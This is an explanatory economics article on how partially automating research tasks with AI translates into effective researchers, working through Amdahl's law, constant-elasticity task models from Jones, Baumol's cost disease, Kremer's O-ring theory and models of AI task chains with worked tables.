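# Partial automation of research and the limits set by the remaining human tasks

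## Research as a set of tasks that people and machines divide

Partial automation of research means that machines carry out some of the tasks in a research project while people carry out the rest. Science has long worked this way, with telescopes, centrifuges and statistical software doing jobs that no unaided person could do. AI systems have considerably widened the range of tasks that machines can do, because they now write code, search the literature, analyse data and draft text. The benefit, measured as the number of extra researchers it would take to match it, depends only loosely on how much AI a laboratory runs, and is often much smaller than the volume of AI work would suggest.

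Automating research matters because new ideas seem to require more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen everywhere else they looked. The hope is that AI can do the work of the extra researchers that universities cannot train fast enough.

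### One paper, from question to publication

An economics paper that uses confidential US Census Bureau records requires several tasks. Someone first has to think of a question and a way to answer it with data, then write a proposal, which the Bureau has to approve. After approval, the economist gets access to a nearby Research Data Center, learns what the variables in the database mean and writes code for the statistical analysis.

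The example comes from the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. His later talk, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), describes what tends to happen next. The data turn out to be imprecise, or there is a problem with how they were constructed, and the economist goes back for a better measure or a different dataset. If a finding survives this, the economist runs further tests to see whether it holds up. The results must then go through a disclosure process before they can leave the Data Center. The economist also has to review the literature, write a paper and meet a journal's requirements.

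Developing a cancer drug involves different tasks. Researchers identify a mutation that drives the tumour, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, and look for a compound that disrupts the protein strongly enough without serious side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people.

Each item on such a list is a task, meaning a piece of research work that someone or something else could do and hand over. How finely to divide the work is partly a matter of choice. O\*NET, the US government's standard database of occupations, is too coarse. Its first entry for computer research scientists is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything such a person does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposes a much finer list for the work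 of AI companies, with over sixty tasks in six groups (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate). Epoch AI split a task whenever machines might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. This rule is sensible because work that feels like one activity can become two tasks once a machine can do only part of it. An economist may not separate writing a regression from deciding which regression answers the question, for example, but a machine might be able to do only one of them.

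Any list of research tasks changes over time. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write each other summary memos, so that task could disappear. Jones notes that new tools can also create new work for people.

The automation share is the fraction of research tasks that AI now performs, weighted by the human time they took before AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the census paper used to take 100 working days, and that AI takes over the coding, the data cleaning and the first draft, which together used to take 50. The automation share is then 50%, even if those are only three of twelve tasks. The weights have to predate AI because a timesheet from today would show almost no hours for a task that AI finishes in minutes, making the share look tiny.

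### Substitutes and complements

In a restaurant kitchen, a food processor and a cook with a knife are substitutes, because the owner can buy the machine and pay for fewer hours of chopping. The cook and the waiter are complements, because each is worth more when the other is there. If finished plates are sitting on the counter waiting for a waiter, a second food processor won't get them to diners any sooner.

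The elasticity of substitution measures how readily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If the elasticity is zero, the buyer uses the inputs in the same proportions whatever they cost. If it is infinite, the buyer switches entirely to whichever input is cheaper. Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere between these extremes.

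When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, the scarce input limits output. A restaurant kitchen can chop vegetables indefinitely, but the number of meals served will level off at some multiple of what the waiters could manage before. When the elasticity is above 1, the scarce input need not limit output, because enough of the plentiful input can keep raising it.

In research, the same machine can substitute for some of a person's work and complement other parts of it. An AI system that writes code substitutes for the hours an economist would spend coding. It also complements the hours the economist spends choosing a question, because a good question is more valuable when the analysis takes less work. Much of the confusion about whether AI "replaces" researchers comes from failing to distinguish these two effects.

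A task becomes a bottleneck when its limited output holds back the whole project, however abundant the output of the other tasks. Jones's illustration is a rocket with a thousand parts and no engine, which will not fly however good the rest of it is. (A related idea, O-ring production, concerns the quality of the steps: one bad step ruins the result.)

### Amdahl's law

The simplest calculation of how much slow tasks limit the gains from speeding up others comes from computer design. In the 1960s many engineers expected real advances to come only from connecting many processors together. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that the gains would be disappointing. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs were for "data management housekeeping", which appeared to be sequential and so could not be divided among processors. A machine built for a single purpose might halve the housekeeping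 but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Even then, housekeeping alone would limit throughput to between five and seven times the sequential rate.

Amdahl's paper contains no equations, and the formula that now carries the name is a later statement of the argument. Let f be the fraction of the original time that goes on work a machine can speed up, and let s be how many times faster that work becomes. The new total time is (1 − f) + f/s of the old one, so the whole job runs

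1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. As s grows, the term f/s shrinks towards nothing and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a university course page, gives the same limit for a program spread over ever more processors. Amdahl's own range fits it: if between a fifth and a seventh of the work stays sequential, the ceiling is five to seven.

Applied to the invented 100-day paper, the formula gives the following.

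| Automation share | Days of human work left | Speed-up if AI does its part ten times faster | Speed-up if AI does its part instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 9.2 | 100 |

If the AI is instant, removing the first 50 days of human work only doubles the pace, while raising the automated share from 90% to 99% removes just nine more days and multiplies the pace by ten. The two right-hand columns show the effect of replacing a fairly fast AI with an infinitely fast one. At a share of 50%, the speed-up rises from 1.8 to 2, which is barely noticeable. At 99%, it increases by a factor of eleven. Better performance on tasks that AI already does therefore helps mainly once few other tasks remain.

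The remaining tasks are also likely to be the harder ones to automate, rather than a random sample. Amdahl wrote of the obstacles inside single computers, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks", and this applies quite well to research too. He added that engineers had historically overcome one such obstacle after another.

The law rests on assumptions that research only partly meets. It treats every project as needing a fixed amount of every task, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero. An economist who can make do with less data by analysing it more thoroughly will gain more than the table shows. In the 2026 talk, Jones also arrives at a factor of two when half the tasks become infinitely productive, but does so by taking a harmonic average, in which small values dominate, and keeping human effort on the other half unchanged. If the people freed from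 the automated half worked on the remaining tasks, output calculated with the same harmonic average would more than double.

Amdahl's law also compares the same job before and after part of it is sped up. Justin Rattner of Intel, in a note printed beside a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, observed that on larger problems the sequential part can shrink to almost nothing, which makes large numbers of processors very efficient. Researchers likewise take on larger problems when a tool makes the work easier. Jones says that a regression on a million observations takes seconds with statistical software and would take a lifetime by hand. No economist ran such regressions by hand, so they took up none of anyone's working time before the software existed and would not enter an automation share based on that time. The software made possible papers that nobody would have attempted without it.

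Jones does not think economics has sped up tenfold as a result, and says the same of astronomy after the telescope and biology after the microscope, while conceding that it is hard to know what to measure. This is an expert's impression and is weak evidence on its own. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if calculation was only part of the difficulty and much of the rest was choosing the right model or finding decisive data.

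### Effective researchers

Speed-ups are hard to compare across laboratories of different sizes, so it helps to convert them into numbers of researchers. A laboratory's number of effective researchers is the number of unaided researchers who would produce the same output as its actual mix of people and AI. If a laboratory has 100 people and AI instantly performs the tasks that used to fill half their time, then on Amdahl's assumptions it has at most 200 effective researchers. If those tasks filled 90% of their time, the maximum is 1,000, and at 99% it is 10,000.

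The conversion holds only if twice as many unaided people would do twice as much research. If they often duplicated each other's work, matching the doubled output would take more than 200 of them.

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output in a given time. It is easily confused with the growth of output on a single task. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, stresses that this does not mean research output grew eightfold, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all put the uplift from coding agents above two, a lower bound well short of eight. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

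Counting copies of an AI system is misleading unless the count specifies which tasks they can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a figure of about 7 million. It divides the estimated number of tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI's AI processes in a day by the number that a human worker effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. Epoch AI says the figure applies only to tasks that AI can currently do. It therefore describes a very large supply of labour for some tasks and none for the others, rather than a research workforce larger than any country's.

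Agent hours have the same defect. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for one AI agent, a system that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. Running time measures input, so adding the one human to the 3.1 agents does not show that each researcher now counts as about four. Some of the running time goes on attempts that fail, and some of the successful work also takes up human time. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

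Agents' hours are spread very unevenly across research tasks. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. If agents could do only half of what researchers used to do, research could speed up at most twofold under Amdahl's law, even if OpenAI ran 3,100 agent-workdays per human workday.

Agent hours can also understate the work done, since an agent may finish in ten minutes some coding that would have taken a person all day. Agent hours can't be converted into researcher hours at a fixed rate.

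OpenAI does not treat the ratio as a measure of progress. The ratio was below one before June 2026, so it more than tripled within a few months, and the company warns that the overall pace of research will probably not rise as fast as such figures. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, with computing power as a further constraint. Converting agent hours into a number of effective researchers would require knowing which tasks the agents cover, how much usable output they produce on each, and how far that output can make up for a shortage of output on other tasks. Jones's general formula combines quantities similar to these three.

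## How a share of automated tasks becomes a number of effective researchers

Jones's formula treats a research project's output as an average of the outputs of its tasks, and the result depends heavily on the type of average. If a project has two equally important tasks, with outputs of 1 and 9, the arithmetic average is 5, the geometric average is 3 and the harmonic average is 1.8. If only the worse task counts, the project's output is 1.

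All four are special cases of one expression:

R = [ ∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ)

R is research output, and r(j) is the output on task j. The tasks lie along a line from 0 to 1, where a tenth of the line stands for tasks that took up a tenth of researchers' time before AI. The integral adds up over the whole line. The parameter θ (theta) sets the kind of average. A value of 1 gives the arithmetic average, values approaching 0 give the geometric average, −1 gives the harmonic average, and minus infinity gives the smallest r(j).

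The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), follows directly from θ:

σ = 1/(1 − θ)

An elasticity σ of 0.5 corresponds to θ = −1, and an elasticity of 1 to θ = 0. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because σ stays the same however much of each task gets done.

Doubling the output of every task doubles R. Ignoring duplicated work, if 100 unaided researchers produce R = 1, a laboratory of 100 people that reaches R = 4 with AI has 400 effective researchers.

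### The ceiling for a fixed workforce

Before AI, the workforce is spread evenly across the tasks, output on every task is 1, and *R* is 1. AI then takes over a share *f* of the tasks and produces *a* times the original output on each of them, where *a* is the AI supply per task.

The people who used to do the automated tasks move to the rest. The same number of people now cover only a fraction 1 − f of the line, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human work as before. That is twice as much if AI has taken half the tasks and ten times as much if it has taken 90%. Putting both groups of tasks into the formula gives

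R = [ f·a^θ + (1 − f)·(1/(1 − f))^θ ]^(1/θ) = [ f·a^θ + (1 − f)^(1−θ) ]^(1/θ)

Now let AI output grow without limit. When θ is negative, a^θ shrinks towards zero and the first term disappears. Only the human term remains, and writing it with σ instead of θ gives the ceiling:

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the same ceiling for AI companies whose models help to develop their successors.

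The ceiling is the product of two gains. The first is the factor 1/(1 − f), which comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks. The second comes from substitution: an economist with unlimited free coding can try every available dataset instead of thinking hard about which one to use. If σ is zero, substitution adds nothing. At σ = 0.5, the two gains are equal, so automating half the tasks can double output at most twice, to 4 times its original level.

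| Elasticity σ | θ | Ceiling if AI does 50% of tasks | Ceiling if AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | −3 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.75 | −1/3 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | −1/9 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

The top row is Amdahl's limit, 1/(1 − f). Jones assigns Amdahl's law to θ = −1, which is right only if the effort on each remaining task never changes.

Further down the table, the ceiling is too high to matter much. As σ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and at σ = 1 there is no ceiling. Even then, large gains may require a lot of AI. With half the tasks automated and σ = 1, total output is the square root of 2a, so producing ten times the original output on each automated task multiplies total output by about 4.5, and producing a million times as much multiplies it by about 1,400.

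The choice of whether to assume σ = 1 therefore matters a lot. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes an economic model that assumes σ = 1 and reaches fully explosive growth once machines perform just 13% of tasks. The column notes that this assumption rules out bottlenecks in the tasks only people can do, and it describes such bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI.

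One possible indication of f comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which measures the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Engadget reported the result in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. If "leads" meant that people no longer spent time on those tasks, and if the weights matched working time before AI, the ceiling would be 1.35 at σ = 0 and 1.8 at σ = 0.5. Both conditions are doubtful. An AI system that leads a task may still need a person's help with it, and staff time measured today would understate the share, for the same reason that timesheets do.

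### When the supply of AI is limited

No laboratory has unlimited AI output. At θ = −1 the formula simplifies to

R = 1 / ( f/a + (1 − f)² )

which holds as long as a is at least 1/(1 − f).

| Automation share f | AI supply per task a | Output R | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 100 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 92 | 100 |

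When AI does half the tasks, a tenfold increase in its output on each one raises R from 3.3 to 3.9, a change so small that a laboratory might not notice it. When AI does 90% of the tasks, the same increase raises R from 10 to 53, and a further tenfold increase less than doubles R.

The condition on a marks the point at which the scarce input switches between human and AI labour. With f = 90% and a = 5, moving the whole workforce to the remaining tenth of the tasks raises output there to ten times the original level, while output on the automated tasks is only five times the original. AI labour is now the scarce input, so returning some people to tasks that AI can already do raises R. R is highest when 45% of the workforce returns. Output is then 5.5 times the original on every task, and R is 5.5, compared with 5.3 if nobody returns.

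In this situation R is a simple sum. The original workforce counts as 1 and AI labour adds 4.5 (five times the original output on 90% of the tasks), for a total of 5.5. Adding AI workers to human workers gives the right number of effective researchers only in this case, and only if AI workers are counted by output rather than running time.

A fixed amount of AI labour also limits the benefit of automating more tasks. Suppose a laboratory has enough AI to match five times its human workforce. If AI can do only half the tasks, output is 3.3 times the original. Output rises as AI becomes able to do more tasks, reaching 6 times the original when 83% are automated, which is Tadepalli's threshold in this example. Automating more tasks beyond that point doesn't increase output, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. Raising output further requires more computing power, or AI that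 uses its computing power more efficiently.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) derives an equivalent condition for machines in the wider economy. Automation raises output only if there is more machinery per automated task than labour per task that people still do. For example, a laboratory whose only robot is already in constant use gains little if the robot becomes able to wash glassware too.

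### Jones's laboratory with a budget

So far the laboratory has had a fixed number of people and has not paid for its AI. Jones's 2025 model instead fixes the research budget, the wage of researchers and the price of machines, and solves for the division of money between the two that gives the fastest progress. "Machines" covers everything from AI systems to microscopes and particle accelerators.

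The model has three inputs: the share of research tasks that machines can perform, their average productivity at those tasks, and θ. When tasks are complements, the average gives extra weight to the tasks machines do badly. Jones mostly sets θ to −1, which is close to estimates for the median research field.

Under the model's adoption condition, a laboratory uses a machine that can do a task only if the machine produces at least as much per dollar as a person would. If the task is solving a certain kind of mathematics problem, the laboratory compares correct solutions per dollar. A machine that solves half as many problems per hour as a mathematician is worth using if it costs a tenth as much, while a more capable machine may be too expensive to use.

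Jones assumes that machines initially account for a third of research spending, because labour's share is around two-thirds in US and OECD statistics. Much of the other third goes on buildings and materials, so the assumption overstates machines' share.

With θ = −1, each limiting result is the squared reciprocal of the share of the original budget spent on tasks that still cost something after the improvement. If machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do, that share is two-thirds, so the result is (3/2)² = 2.25. For other elasticities, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ) instead of 2, as in the ceiling for a fixed workforce.

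| What machines do infinitely well | Gain with a fixed budget (Jones) | Gain with the same staff and other equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Half of current machine tasks | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All current machine tasks | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Those, plus 25% of human tasks | 4 | 2.7 |
| Those, plus 90% of human tasks | 225 | 150 |

The right-hand column uses the same formula but assumes no new hiring, which shows how much of Jones's gain depends on hiring. Once machines cost almost nothing per unit of work, the laboratory can take the third of its budget that it used to spend on machines and spend it on people instead, employing 50% more of them at the old wage. The 2.25 is the product of a factor of 1.5 from the better machines and a factor of 1.5 from the new staff.

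One laboratory can probably do this, but if every laboratory tried at once, they would bid up wages long before they found half as many researchers again. Jones defends fixed prices as a starting point because research and development is only about 3% of the economy, but accepts that prices could shift if AI transformed many sectors together. This argument is more convincing for the price of electricity than for the wages of people who take a decade to train. For a whole field over a few years, the right-hand column is likely to be more accurate.

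The figure of 225 is also fragile because it requires telescopes, buildings and chemicals to become infinitely productive along with the AI. Suppose instead that they still take half of the original machine spending, or a sixth of the total budget. The tenth of human tasks that remain takes another fifteenth. Together these make up 7/30 of the original budget, and the gain falls from 225 to about 18. Jones makes the same point more generally, suggesting that pure mathematics might speed up enormously but drug development or particle physics only modestly.

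Jones also asks what it would take to speed up progress tenfold, which is one definition of "transformative" AI. At θ = −1, machines would have to take over at least about half of the tasks that people now do (about 61% without extra hiring), however good the machines are. At the minimum of about half, the machines would have to be infinitely productive. If they take over 60% of human tasks, they need to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, and at 80% about ten times as productive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Jones answers that millions of cheap geniuses would not bring a tenfold speed-up if more than half of human research tasks needed someone outside the datacenter.

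Automating a large share of tasks is not enough either. If machines initially do half the tasks for a third of the money, and then take over the rest with the same average productivity, progress speeds up by a factor of only 2.25. If the machines are barely worth their cost to begin with, automating every remaining task at that productivity brings no gain, because the laboratory spends as much on the new machines as it saves on wages.

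### Why spending drifts to the slow tasks

In Jones's model, a 1% improvement in machines speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of spending, so a share of one third gives a speedup of a third of 1%. But the share changes as machines improve, and it falls if tasks are complements.

Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example, with 90% of its tasks automated, pays people and AI according to what a little more of each would add to output. AI gets 90% of the spending when its supply per task is 10, 47% when it is 100, and only 8% when it is 1,000. The other 92% then goes to people working on the remaining tenth of the tasks. AI is now doing a hundred times as much work on each automated task as it did when supply was 10, but another 1% of it would add less than 0.1% to output.

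Economists know this as Baumol's cost disease. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it hardly changes. For example, a half-hour piece for five horn players always takes two and a half hours of musicians' time. If factory productivity and wages both rise by 2% a year, the labour cost of a manufactured article stays the same. Musicians have to earn roughly what they could earn elsewhere, so their wages rise too, and a performance that takes the same number of hours costs 2% more each year.

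Baumol then considered two outcomes. If customers can easily do without the slow product, its production shrinks or disappears, as had happened with large country houses. If they keep buying it in the same proportion to everything else, more and more of the workforce moves into producing it and economic growth slows towards zero. Research with a low σ resembles the second case. A laboratory that responded to the rising cost of clinical trials by running fewer trials and more literature searches would get few drugs approved.

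Aghion and colleagues built the mechanism into a model of tasks. In the model, automating more tasks raises the machines' share of spending, but accumulating more machines for the tasks already automated lowers it, because the price of those tasks falls faster than their use grows. These two effects can balance so that labour receives around two-thirds of income even as the fraction of tasks that people perform approaches zero.

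Computers seem to fit the pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew rapidly. An elasticity below 1 would produce this decline. However, the figures cover all private business, so they are only indirect evidence about research.

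The parallel with Baumol is limited. In his account, some activities are inherently slow because the labour is itself the product, as when people pay to hear horn players perform. But hardly anyone wants a scientific result for the hours that went into it, so a research task that has stayed slow for a century might still speed up abruptly if someone invents a machine for it. The cost mechanism gives no way to predict which tasks those will be.

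### Missing pieces

The line of tasks has a fixed length, so it leaves out new tasks that tools create. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observed that computing had transformed important tasks in particle physics while people continued to do a high share of the research. A laboratory that automates half its old tasks may acquire several new ones, and an automation share calculated from the old list will not include them.

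Jones and Tonetti explain that adding tasks to the formula is awkward. When tasks are complements, each new one is another potential bottleneck, so a longer list can reduce output. They avoid this by keeping the tasks fixed and letting people invent new procedures for them. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. This approach works reasonably well for farming but is less convincing for research, where some tasks, such as sequencing a genome, are new.

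Jones's multiples also describe only the moment after AI improves. What happens next depends on whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose AI quadruples research output, which then stays at its new level. A technology's percentage growth rate will at first quadruple. If ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded, that rate will drift back down, though the technology will remain permanently better than it would have been. A forecast that extended the initial fourfold growth for twenty years would then be much too high.

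Faster progress in one field doesn't necessarily speed up progress in the whole economy. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because the economy averages over technologies much as a research project averages over tasks. If software improves ten times as fast but medicine, housing and energy do not, people will mostly notice that software has become cheap.

The formula also treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task. Tadepalli states explicitly that AI that does a task outstandingly well counts the same as AI that does it adequately at low cost. This assumption may be harmless for running statistical tests, but it is hard to believe for choosing the research question. A thousand mediocre questions can't replace one good one, and a project built on the wrong question can fail even if everyone does the rest of the work perfectly.

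## Why one poor step can spoil the whole

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, devised a formula for production in which quantity can't make up for poor quality. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction.

Leaving out machinery, Kremer's formula for the expected output of a process with n tasks is

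Y = n · B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

B is output per worker when everyone does every task perfectly. Each q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after one person works on one task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who always reduces the product's value by 5%, or someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and makes the product worthless the other 5%. The second reading usually suits research better, because a wrongly merged dataset can invalidate a paper's conclusion.

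If a project has ten steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is 60% (0.95¹⁰). If a machine that succeeds 80% of the time takes over one step, that chance drops to 50%.

A weak step also reduces the benefit of doing the other steps well. Perfecting the statistics, for instance, achieves little if the data are probably wrong. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of two tasks cuts output by 75%, and it cuts the benefit of improving any other task by the same proportion.

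A shortage of quantity is easier to fix than poor quality. A laboratory with too few sequenced samples can sequence more. But in Kremer's formula, adding workers can't make up for low quality within a single run of the process, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. A firm can only repeat the whole process, so quantity becomes the number of complete attempts and quality the fraction that succeed.

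Suppose machines do nine of the ten steps instantly, and all ten used to take equally long. Amdahl's law then allows ten times as many attempts. If the machines are also perfect, the success rate rises from 60% to a maximum of 95%, because the person's step still fails one time in twenty. But if the machines succeed only 80% of the time on each step, just 13% of attempts succeed. The extra attempts then produce only about twice as many sound results as before, and there are nearly seven unsound results for each sound one.

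### Freed time makes the other steps better

The drop from 60% to 50% does not account for how people use the time the machine saves them. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model this in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among n tasks whose qualities are multiplied together. The firm can rent machines to do any of the tasks at a fixed quality, m, and the worker then spends no time on the automated tasks.

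Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the consequences. The quality of each manual task is proportional to the hours the worker gives it. Let q be that quality when the worker does all n tasks, so that output is q^n. Once machines take over k tasks, each remaining task gets n/(n − k) times as many hours, and output becomes

m^k · (q · n/(n − k))^(n − k)

Output rises if the machines are at least as good as the worker was. It can also rise if they are somewhat worse, because the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. If machines take over five of ten tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the others, and output stays the same if the machines are half as good as the worker used to be.

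That threshold is far too lenient for most research. In the model, doubling the time doubles the quality, but a 95% success rate can't double. The ten-step project gives a more cautious estimate. Suppose machines that succeed 93% of the time take over five steps, and people, with twice as long for each of the other five, raise their success rate from 95% to 99%. The project then succeeds 66% of the time, up from 60%, even though the machines are worse than the people they replaced.

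| Machine steps | Human steps | Success of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ten at 95% | 60% |
| One at 80% | Nine at 95% | 50% |
| Five at 93% | Five at 95% | 54% |
| Five at 93% | Five at 97% | 60% |
| Five at 93% | Five at 99% | 66% |
| Five at 90% | Five at 99% | 56% |

The gain can easily become a loss. If people succeed 99% of the time on each step, the machines must succeed at least 91.2% of the time to break even. If the machines stay at 93%, people must reach about 97%, which means cutting their error rate from 5% to 3%. If a laboratory automates half the steps and then dismisses half its staff, the remaining steps get no extra care and the overall success rate falls to 54%. The same happens if checking the machines' work uses up the time they saved.

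Focus also helps much less when a machine takes only one step. In the second row of the table, people have a ninth more time for each of the other nine steps. They would have to cut their error rate by over a third to get back to 60%.

Workers may not spend the time that automation frees on what the project needs. Gans (2026) points out in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* that an employer can pay for a minimum amount of time on a task but can't stop people from putting extra time into tasks they enjoy. A scientist who no longer has to write documentation might spend the afternoon improving a favourite piece of software instead of rechecking the measurements.

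Learning by doing is a further obstacle. According to the working paper *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task can make a worker better at related ones, so workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks then has little or no effect on output. An economist who has never cleaned a dataset, for example, may be bad at noticing when a result comes from a coding error in the data.

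### Why machines arrive in bundles

Gans and Goldfarb draw three results from their model. The first is that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm can't decide about each task separately. Suppose there are ten tasks, the machines exactly match the worker's original quality, and output starts at 1. Automating one task raises output to 2.6, and automating a second raises it to 6.0. The second machine adds more than twice as much as the first because it multiplies a larger product. (These gains are so large because the model lets quality rise in proportion to time on every remaining task.)

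The second result is that firms may adopt several machines at once even if the machines improve smoothly. In the same example, suppose renting a machine for one task costs 2 units of output. The first machine adds only 1.6, so on its own it loses money. The first two together add 5.0 and cost 4, so renting both is profitable. The most profitable choice is to rent no machines if they are 80% as good as the worker originally was, but four if they are 81% as good. The machines could therefore improve steadily for years with no effect on this firm before it automated four tasks at once.

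The third result is that pay can rise under partial automation, because better work on the automated tasks raises the value of whatever the worker still does. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a similar argument that the economist David Autor made in 2015, that more reliable, cheaper or faster machine steps increase "the value of the remaining human links in the production chain". Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, indices of jobs' exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

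The result about pay is the least certain of the three. Gans cautions in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat, because the firm then has an alternative to the worker. Imas adds that a firm gains most from automating the last manual task in a job, because only that saves the entire wage. For research, the more useful implication is that an hour of a scientist's attention can become more valuable as machines take over the surrounding work, if the machines do it well.

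### Chains of AI steps

The focus mechanism does not account for the order of tasks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show that this order can determine which tasks go to AI. They describe a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does only one of these steps, the data scientist has to check its output before going on, but if AI does the three middle steps in a row, the data scientist checks only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run an AI chain.

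A longer chain needs fewer checks but fails more often. In the model, the worker keeps asking for new attempts until one succeeds. The expected human time for a chain is the time to prompt the AI and check the last step once, divided by the product of all the steps' success rates. These rates multiply as in Kremer's formula, but a failure adds human time instead of ruining the output.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three consecutive steps.

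| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

A manager who looked at each step separately would give the first two to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 units. Giving all three to AI as one chain takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The second step goes to AI even though AI fails at it 70% of the time and a person could do it in about half the time. If a person did it, the chain would break, and someone would have to spend about 25 units on the first step.

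This saving depends on a quick check of the final output revealing a mistake in any of the three steps. That is plausible for a program that either runs or crashes, but much less so for a report based on the wrong variable, which may read perfectly well. If a reliable check took more than about nine units instead of four, the chain would be slower than the original arrangement.

A step's position matters as well as its difficulty. In another of their examples, AI does two of a project's steps fairly well and the other two badly. When the two kinds of step alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. When the two steps that AI does well are next to each other, AI does both as a chain, and the total falls to 24.2. The share of steps automated rises from zero to half (57% by time), even though AI's abilities are the same.

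A small improvement in AI can save a lot of time if it makes it worthwhile for AI to do a longer chain of steps. Demirer and colleagues consider a hard step that takes 6 units of time by hand, followed by an easy one that takes 8 by hand or 4 to check if AI does it. AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α¹¹. Below α = 0.5, the worker does both steps. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy one, and above that it does both. Raising α from 0.85 to 0.92 saves about 0.4 units, while raising it from 0.92 to 0.99 saves 5.8, so a laboratory that extrapolated from the first improvement would badly underestimate the second.

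Some evidence of chaining comes from ordinary work. Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people use Anthropic's Claude with two sources on the order of tasks, business processes documented by practitioners and lists of occupational tasks ordered by a language model. In both, the steps that AI performs are next to each other more often than would be expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI is also more likely to perform those whose neighbouring steps it performs, and it performs fewer steps in workflows where the suitable ones are scattered. These patterns fit the model, but they come from general occupations and business processes such as procurement, so they provide little evidence about whether a chain of research steps produces correct results.

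### Second attempts

Kremer's basic formula describes a single run, but research often allows another try. Suppose a machine does all ten steps of a project and succeeds 80% of the time at each. A single run then succeeds only 11% of the time. If someone notices each failure immediately and repeats just that step, the project takes an average of 12.5 steps instead of ten. If failures only become apparent at the end and the whole run has to start again, it takes about 93 steps. The difference comes entirely from when people discover the machine's mistakes.

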